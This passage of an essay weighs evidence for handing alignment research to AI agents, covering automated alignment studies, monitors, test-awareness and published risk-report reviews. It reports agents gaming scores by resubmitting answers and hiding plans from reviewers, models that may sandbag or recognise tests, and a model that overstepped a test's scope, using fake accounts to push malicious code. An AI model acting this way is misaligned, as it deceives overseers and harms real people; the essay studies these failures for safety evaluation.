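| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2× |
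| Sycophancy | 26% | 2× |

Each fault also had a benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten, and the gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to larger models. The methods also did better on almost every fault in conversations of up to five turns with an AI auditor that invented its own scenarios.

Much of this depended on people choosing good benchmarks. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The check on side effects was also fairly loose. The models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check allowed every drop.

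For comparison, 28 researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the faults. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the side-effects check and scored above zero, which a second attempt might have fixed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 2 points (an invented figure), the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. But the human ideas didn't help as starting points either, since 30 runs that began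 with one did no better than 30 that didn't.

A smaller experiment came closer to Agent N working on Agent N+1. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised that version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten faults Sonnet was trying to fix, so it can't show whether the two versions were similarly safe in other ways.

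### Agents that gamed the score

An earlier experiment shows how much effort it can take to ensure that a score measures what it is meant to measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to teach it. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

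Their measure is the "performance gap recovered":

(score after training − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

The strong model's best score is its score after training on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60 per cent and the strong model's best score is 80 per cent, a method that gets the strong model to 75 per cent recovers three-quarters of the gap.

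Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about which chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

That success carried over only partly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on programming, and the second best made programming worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved results by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, since they tried only a simple version.

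The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. On programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some trained with many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score highest. Others changed a single answer and resubmitted the whole set, using the change in score to work out the correct answer.

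The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Held-out questions also missed some tricks, which exploited patterns that the held-out mathematics and programming questions shared. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and recommended testing every method on entirely new datasets.

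The August study had tighter controls, and its monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The monitors may have missed some cases, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

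### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it, a skill that matters in all experimental research. The model under test designed the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried them out. The eight AI research tasks included making models resist hostile prompts, which is close to alignment research.

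The measure is how much computing a model needs to match the best human attempt at each task. If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 against the best attempts by 24 experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

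This is good evidence that AI can now direct experiments very well when someone else has chosen the problem and how to score it. Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure whether models can choose problems worth solving, and they deliberately picked tasks that are easy to verify.

One of their variations, which hid the scoring rule and the validation data on four tasks, is more informative about alignment, where researchers often have to invent their own measure. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, both drops could be chance. The experts never tried this version, so they might have slowed down too. The models nearly always built their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly made them from its own training data, and the tests often predicted the real score poorly. An agent that built a test for deception in this way could honestly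 report success when it had failed.

The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A model could score better on the task and still have this weakness, which could matter a great deal in a safety assessment, where a lucky result might persuade a company that a model is safe.

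### What a reliable score does to the weights

When a separate program tests whether a method works, the company has less need to believe the agent. In the August study, a bad method got a low score however persuasive its paper was, and wasted about half an hour of computing. The better agents were the ones that found working methods faster. Competence therefore matters most in this kind of research, as it does when an agent deploys billing software under automated tests.

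Integrity still matters, because an agent can game the score and a score does more to prevent false claims than hidden faults. An agent that writes training data for its successor could raise the successor's scores on all ten benchmarks while adding a weakness that none of them tests for. Even so, Carlsmith expects experiments to leave a saboteur far fewer options than verbal argument would.

Judging whether the score measures alignment is still hard, because a model may only have learned to recognise the tests. Some faults have no benchmark, for example because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise in such cases.

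A saboteur could also concentrate on the work that remains hard to check. In the original research case, the agent did 20 pieces of work, and the loss was 140 from honest error and 4,000*m* from sabotage, where *m* is the probability that the agent is a saboteur. Suppose 16 of the pieces become as easy to check as the billing work, so that checks catch 95 per cent of errors and 90 per cent of sabotage, while the other four stay as they were. The loss from error falls to 36. If the saboteur can tamper with each piece only once, it will use four of its ten attempts on the hard-to-check pieces and six on the rest, and the loss from sabotage falls to 1,900*m*.

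The company is much better off, but the break-even point has dropped from 3.5 to 1.9 per cent. Honest errors occur in all 20 pieces, so checking 16 of them better removes most of the errors, but the saboteur can still fully exploit the other four. Competence may therefore matter most in the part of a research programme that can be checked, even though integrity accounts for more of the remaining risk in the programme as a whole.

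### Automating the checkable part first

Carlsmith proposes to take advantage of this difference. Companies would first automate research they can test by experiment, then use large amounts of it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work.

For example, agents could run thousands of experiments on debate, in which one AI argues for a true answer and another for a false one, to learn which rules lead an uninformed judge to the truth. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people do better. Other experiments could study whether an AI that behaves well on easy problems also behaves well on harder ones whose answers people can still check. Anthropic hopes that if the weak-to-strong research produces a method that works widely enough, it could help train agents to evaluate fuzzier tasks.

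The main worry is that errors will carry over from checkable work to the rest. Suppose graders are right 98 per cent of the time on easy and medium questions but only 60 per cent on hard ones (invented figures). One AI learns to give correct answers, while another learns to give answers that graders prefer. The two will agree on nearly all the easy and medium questions, so both will seem ready for the hard ones. There, the second AI will be right only 60 per cent of the time, even if it isn't scheming, and the graders won't notice.

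Planted mistakes can help tell the two apart, because the experimenters know the right answer even when the graders don't. But people can plant only the kinds of mistake they already understand. Carlsmith accepts that these experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where people agree less about the answers, and suggests starting with narrower questions that philosophers do agree on.

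The evidence on whether methods carry over to new tasks is mixed. The methods for removing the ten faults worked on new benchmarks and larger models, but the best weak-to-strong method recovered only half as much of the gap on programming as on mathematics. In both studies, the researchers could score both the old and new tasks, but they could not do this with most conceptual research.

How much this matters depends on how much conceptual work is necessary. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts without any major conceptual advance that they can't test. But the case for trusting that AI would still be partly conceptual, because someone would have to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk, and could make mistakes at many points.

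Automating the checkable work will also increase the share of time spent on the rest. If checkable work takes up 80 per cent of a research programme's time and agents do it ten times faster, the hard-to-check share rises from 20 to 71 per cent. A company racing its competitors would then have a strong incentive to give agents that work too, although it would have much less evidence that they could do it well or would report it honestly.

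## How can each component be tested before work is handed over?

A company can get more evidence about some components than others, and the component whose absence does the most expected harm may be fairly easy to test. Suppose that in the original research case, the company has measured the agent's error rate as between 18 and 22 per cent, which puts the expected loss from honest error between 126 and 154. Its best guess is a 1 per cent chance that the agent is a saboteur, for an expected loss of 40, but it could defend any figure from 0.1 to 5 per cent, which would put the loss between 4 and 200. Honest error probably does more harm, but nearly all the uncertainty is about sabotage, and the defensible probabilities of sabotage include some above the break-even point of 3.5 per cent.

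More tests of skill would hardly change the company's estimate of its total losses. A good test of integrity could change it a great deal, but integrity tests are much harder to design.

### Clymer's two conditions

In 2025, Joshua Clymer argued that handing a task to AI agents improves safety if the agents meet two conditions, both of which compare them with the people they would replace. The capability condition requires the agents to be more capable than those people at everything the task involves. The trust condition requires them to be more trustworthy, which means roughly that they are as safe as they appear to be and will stay at least as safe as people until they finish the task.

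The capability condition covers competence and reliability, while the trust condition is closer to integrity and benevolence. But Clymer, unusually, defines an agent as trustworthy if its behaviour in tests represents how it will behave in real use, in every respect that matters for safety. Trustworthiness in this sense depends partly on the quality of the tests.

The standard is easier to meet because it is based on people. Clymer notes that human researchers are partly trying to do good work and partly seeking their colleagues' approval, and sometimes leak secrets or make mistakes. But an agent can outperform people and still be dangerous to rely on. If human researchers would wrongly approve a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time and the agent 25 per cent (invented figures), the company might do better to hold the model back than to trust either. Clymer's conditions are meant only to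 show whether a handover is safer than continued human oversight. Clymer also agrees that AI should probably face much stricter checks than people do, because we have far more experience of people.

Clymer expects the trust condition to be harder to verify. People can judge capability just by observing how well the agents work, but to judge trustworthiness they also need a reason to think that good behaviour will continue. Such a reason is hard to find if the agents might be faking good behaviour, or if the real task is very different from the tests. A task that would take people years takes a lot of resources to imitate in a test.

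The argument depends on people being able to recognise capable work, which is a safer assumption for deploying software than for assessing a new model.

### What tests of competence miss

The simplest test is a work trial, in which a company uses the agent on its own projects and records how often staff correct its work or accept it unchanged. The conditions are realistic, but trials are usually short, and staff may accept work because it is convincing. A trial can also amount to little more than a survey of opinion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way. Most of the autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the judgement of its ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported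 its conclusion.

Long tasks are closer to real research. In June, METR (2026) reported that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks. But the original program gives the right output for any input, while a safety assessment has no original to compare it with.

Results on long tasks are also easy to misread. METR's "time horizon" is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) cautioned that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently. Succeeding half the time is a low standard for work in which every part has to be right. If its failures were independent, an agent that succeeds at half of its week-long tasks would complete five in a row only 3 per cent of the time.

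Clymer also suggests testing whether agents can rediscover research. A developer could leave all AI safety research from 2024 out of a model's training data, then ask the model to make progress from where the field stood at the end of 2023. If it reproduced many of that year's results much faster than people had, that would be some evidence that it could handle long projects. Clymer expects companies to be able to afford only a few such tests.

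Results can also leak into an agent's training data, because later papers often mention earlier results. Suppose an agent rediscovers 40 of 100 results, including all 25 that had leaked. It found only 15 of the other 75 unaided, or 20 per cent. The test also rewards an agent for agreeing with researchers' 2024 conclusions, including any mistakes nobody has noticed yet.

A more basic problem is that all these tests need somebody who knows the right answer or can at least recognise it, so they can't directly show competence at research that nobody can check. Suppose an agent scores two standard deviations above the average agent on checkable research. Agents with that score will average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on uncheckable research if skill at the two kinds has a correlation of 0.8, but only 0.4 if the correlation is 0.2. Measuring the correlation would require someone to score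 the uncheckable research.

Rediscovery partly gets round this by testing an agent on some of the questions that people could only argue about in 2024 but can now answer. An agent that answers them well without the later evidence has shown judgement on work that was hard to check at the time. But the sample is biased, since it contains only questions that turned out to have answers people could find. Redwood Research's Greenblatt raises the related problem that developers may be able to make an AI better suited to hard-to-check work without being able to tell when it is good enough.

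### Why good conduct in tests proves little

Honesty is harder to test than programming ability, because a dishonest agent can pass an honesty test by being honest until the test is over, while an agent that can't program will fail a hard programming test however hard it tries.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". A company can't safely run its tests in those situations, because a failed test could be the disaster the test was meant to prevent. It has to test the agent in situations where misbehaviour would not succeed, then infer what the agent would do in situations where it might succeed. If the agent can tell the two kinds of situation apart, it can behave well in every test for reasons that won't apply later.

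This problem already affects published assessments. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found Claude Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could have come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Good scores alone can't show which, because either would produce them.

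### What a lapse reveals

Bad conduct is often more informative than good conduct. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004) drew on earlier psychology to explain why people treat evidence of competence and integrity differently. One success is good evidence of competence, because an incompetent person could hardly have managed it, and people will excuse the occasional failure. One honest act is weak evidence of integrity, because dishonest people are often honest when it suits them, but a single lie can be enough to judge someone dishonest.

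In one set of experiments, participants watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accountant was accused of not knowing the rules. Denial worked better when the accusation was deliberately misreporting income, apparently because admitting dishonesty did more damage than the apology could repair.

Those experiments are about how people judge one another, but the asymmetry can also arise in a calculation about AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest, that a dishonest agent would file a false report in 5 per cent of tests, and that an honest one would do so by mistake in 0.1 per cent.

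| Evidence | Probability that the agent is dishonest |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One accurate report | 9.6% |
| 48 accurate reports in a row | 1% |
| One false report | 85% |

If a dishonest agent recognised nine tests in ten and behaved honestly in those, it would take about 600 accurate reports to reach 1 per cent. If it recognised every test, no number of accurate reports would be enough.

Real lapses are harder to interpret because they depend on the circumstances. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum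 reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

That is strong evidence that Mythos 5 would overstep its limits again in similar tests. It is weaker evidence about how the model would behave when asked to deploy billing software rather than break into something, but a company would be unwise to ignore it.

In four other incidents, the model's beliefs about its situation matter more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. A model that believed the instructions might have thought it could not harm anyone. If so, it failed partly in judgement, because it did not work out that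 the systems were real.

Companies also have to find the lapses. Anthropic found three of those incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed the set containing the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, which is reassuring about break-ins of this kind. But the scan began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would not have caught an agent that quietly wrote easy questions for a deception test.

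Benevolence is even harder to test, because there may be no rule or log to check the agent's conduct against. A company could plant a problem outside the agent's assignment, such as a line in the billing specification that charges some customers twice. It could ask 50 copies of the agent to look for problems in the specification and give another 50 the ordinary job of deploying it. If 46 copies found the fault when asked but only 20 mentioned it unasked, lack of skill would not explain most of the gap, though inattention might. Even if most copies mentioned the fault unasked, the reason could be only that training had rewarded agents for pointing out faults. The company would learn more from cases where speaking up made the agent's own work look worse.

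### Judging the output or the process

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, which helps explain why alignment research and operational tasks need different tests. If a bill is correct, it doesn't matter to the customer what sort of agent produced it. When people can't tell whether a safety assessment is correct, they have to learn more about the agent and how its developers trained it.

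People can judge an output by reading it themselves or with help from other AI systems, which might look for mistakes or argue against its conclusions. Carlsmith is unsure how much such help can achieve. It seems hard, for example, to help typical online survey workers evaluate new research in string theory.

Researchers can judge the process by studying how an agent behaves on tasks that people can check, and how well that behaviour carries over to tasks that are harder to check. They can also look inside the model for signs of what it is doing. Most real evaluations combine the two approaches.

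Carlsmith thinks studying a model's behaviour can be extremely powerful even if researchers can't see much of what happens inside it, but only if the model isn't scheming.

Greenblatt's proposal for deference similarly says that before developers rely on an AI's behaviour in tests, they should deal separately with anything that could make the tests very misleading. Besides scheming, Greenblatt lists awareness of being tested, attempts by outsiders to hijack the AI, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. For example, an attacker might poison the data so that the model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase. The company could run 10,000 tests without that phrase and find nothing wrong.

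The order makes sense, because extra tests add little if the agent can recognize all of them as tests. But developers have no reliable way to complete the first step. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI would try to weaken or escape people's control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

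Greenblatt also allows for deferring to AI on individual tasks, so a company could start with evidence for only the tasks it hands over. However, a scheming agent could still use one of those tasks to affect the rest of the work.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It relied more on what real models could not do than on evidence of their good intentions. The company had previously called the risk "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

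The argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do serious harm without getting caught. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally would very likely have been noticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and its own alignment tests. Other claims are about the safeguards that would limit the harm from a misaligned model. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, or be more aware of tests, than it believes.

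Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight", so it was not a new set of tests. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

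Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore accept the conclusion without accepting all the evidence for the models' good intentions. In the formula for expected losses, a model that is bad at sabotage will get few attempts past the checks, however likely it is to try. Evidence that a model is bad at sabotage can therefore substitute for evidence of its integrity, provided that the model isn't sandbagging.

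That kind of reassurance may not last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But it found that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. So even with extensive access, outside experts could not be sure how capable the models were.

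An agent's limited ability is also a poor reason to trust it with a safety assessment. The job requires understanding how tests of AI models work and how they can fail. A saboteur would need much the same knowledge to defeat those tests, so an agent skilled enough to do the job may also be skilled enough to sabotage it.

### The evidence needed for each handover

Suppose the billing company's agent makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 supervised deployments. The company can then be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is between about 1.2 and 3.1 per cent. Suppose it also hires people to attempt sabotage 100 times, and its checks catch 90 attempts. The true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 82 per cent. Even then, with the error loss of 10 from the original case, sabotage would be the larger worry only if the probability that the agent is disposed to sabotage were above 11 per cent.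 The company therefore doesn't need precise evidence about the agent's motives, as long as the hired saboteurs are about as inventive as the agent would be.

For the safety assessment, a track record is much less useful. If the agent has assessed ten earlier models and people later confirm that it was right each time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, people would need about 300 correct assessments in a row, all similar to the new one.

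| | Deploying billing software | Assessing a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Error rate in supervised deployments | Old questions that people have since settled, plus sets of studies with a hidden shared flaw |
| Reliability | Repeated runs with reworded instructions and failing tools | Separate assessments of the same evidence by several copies |
| Integrity | Comparison of reports with logs, plus staged sabotage to test the checks | The same, plus evidence that the agent is not scheming or recognising the tests |
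| Benevolence | Some unprompted warnings about faults in the specification | Repeated unprompted warnings about dangers that nobody listed, including some that count against the agent's own work |

The billing company could collect most of its evidence in a few weeks and keep adding to it after the handover. The company with the new model might never get good enough evidence that its agent isn't scheming. It could still have the agent run experiments whose results people can check, and have people combine those results into the final assessment. That would leave the hardest judgements to people, who may also miss a flaw that the experiments share.
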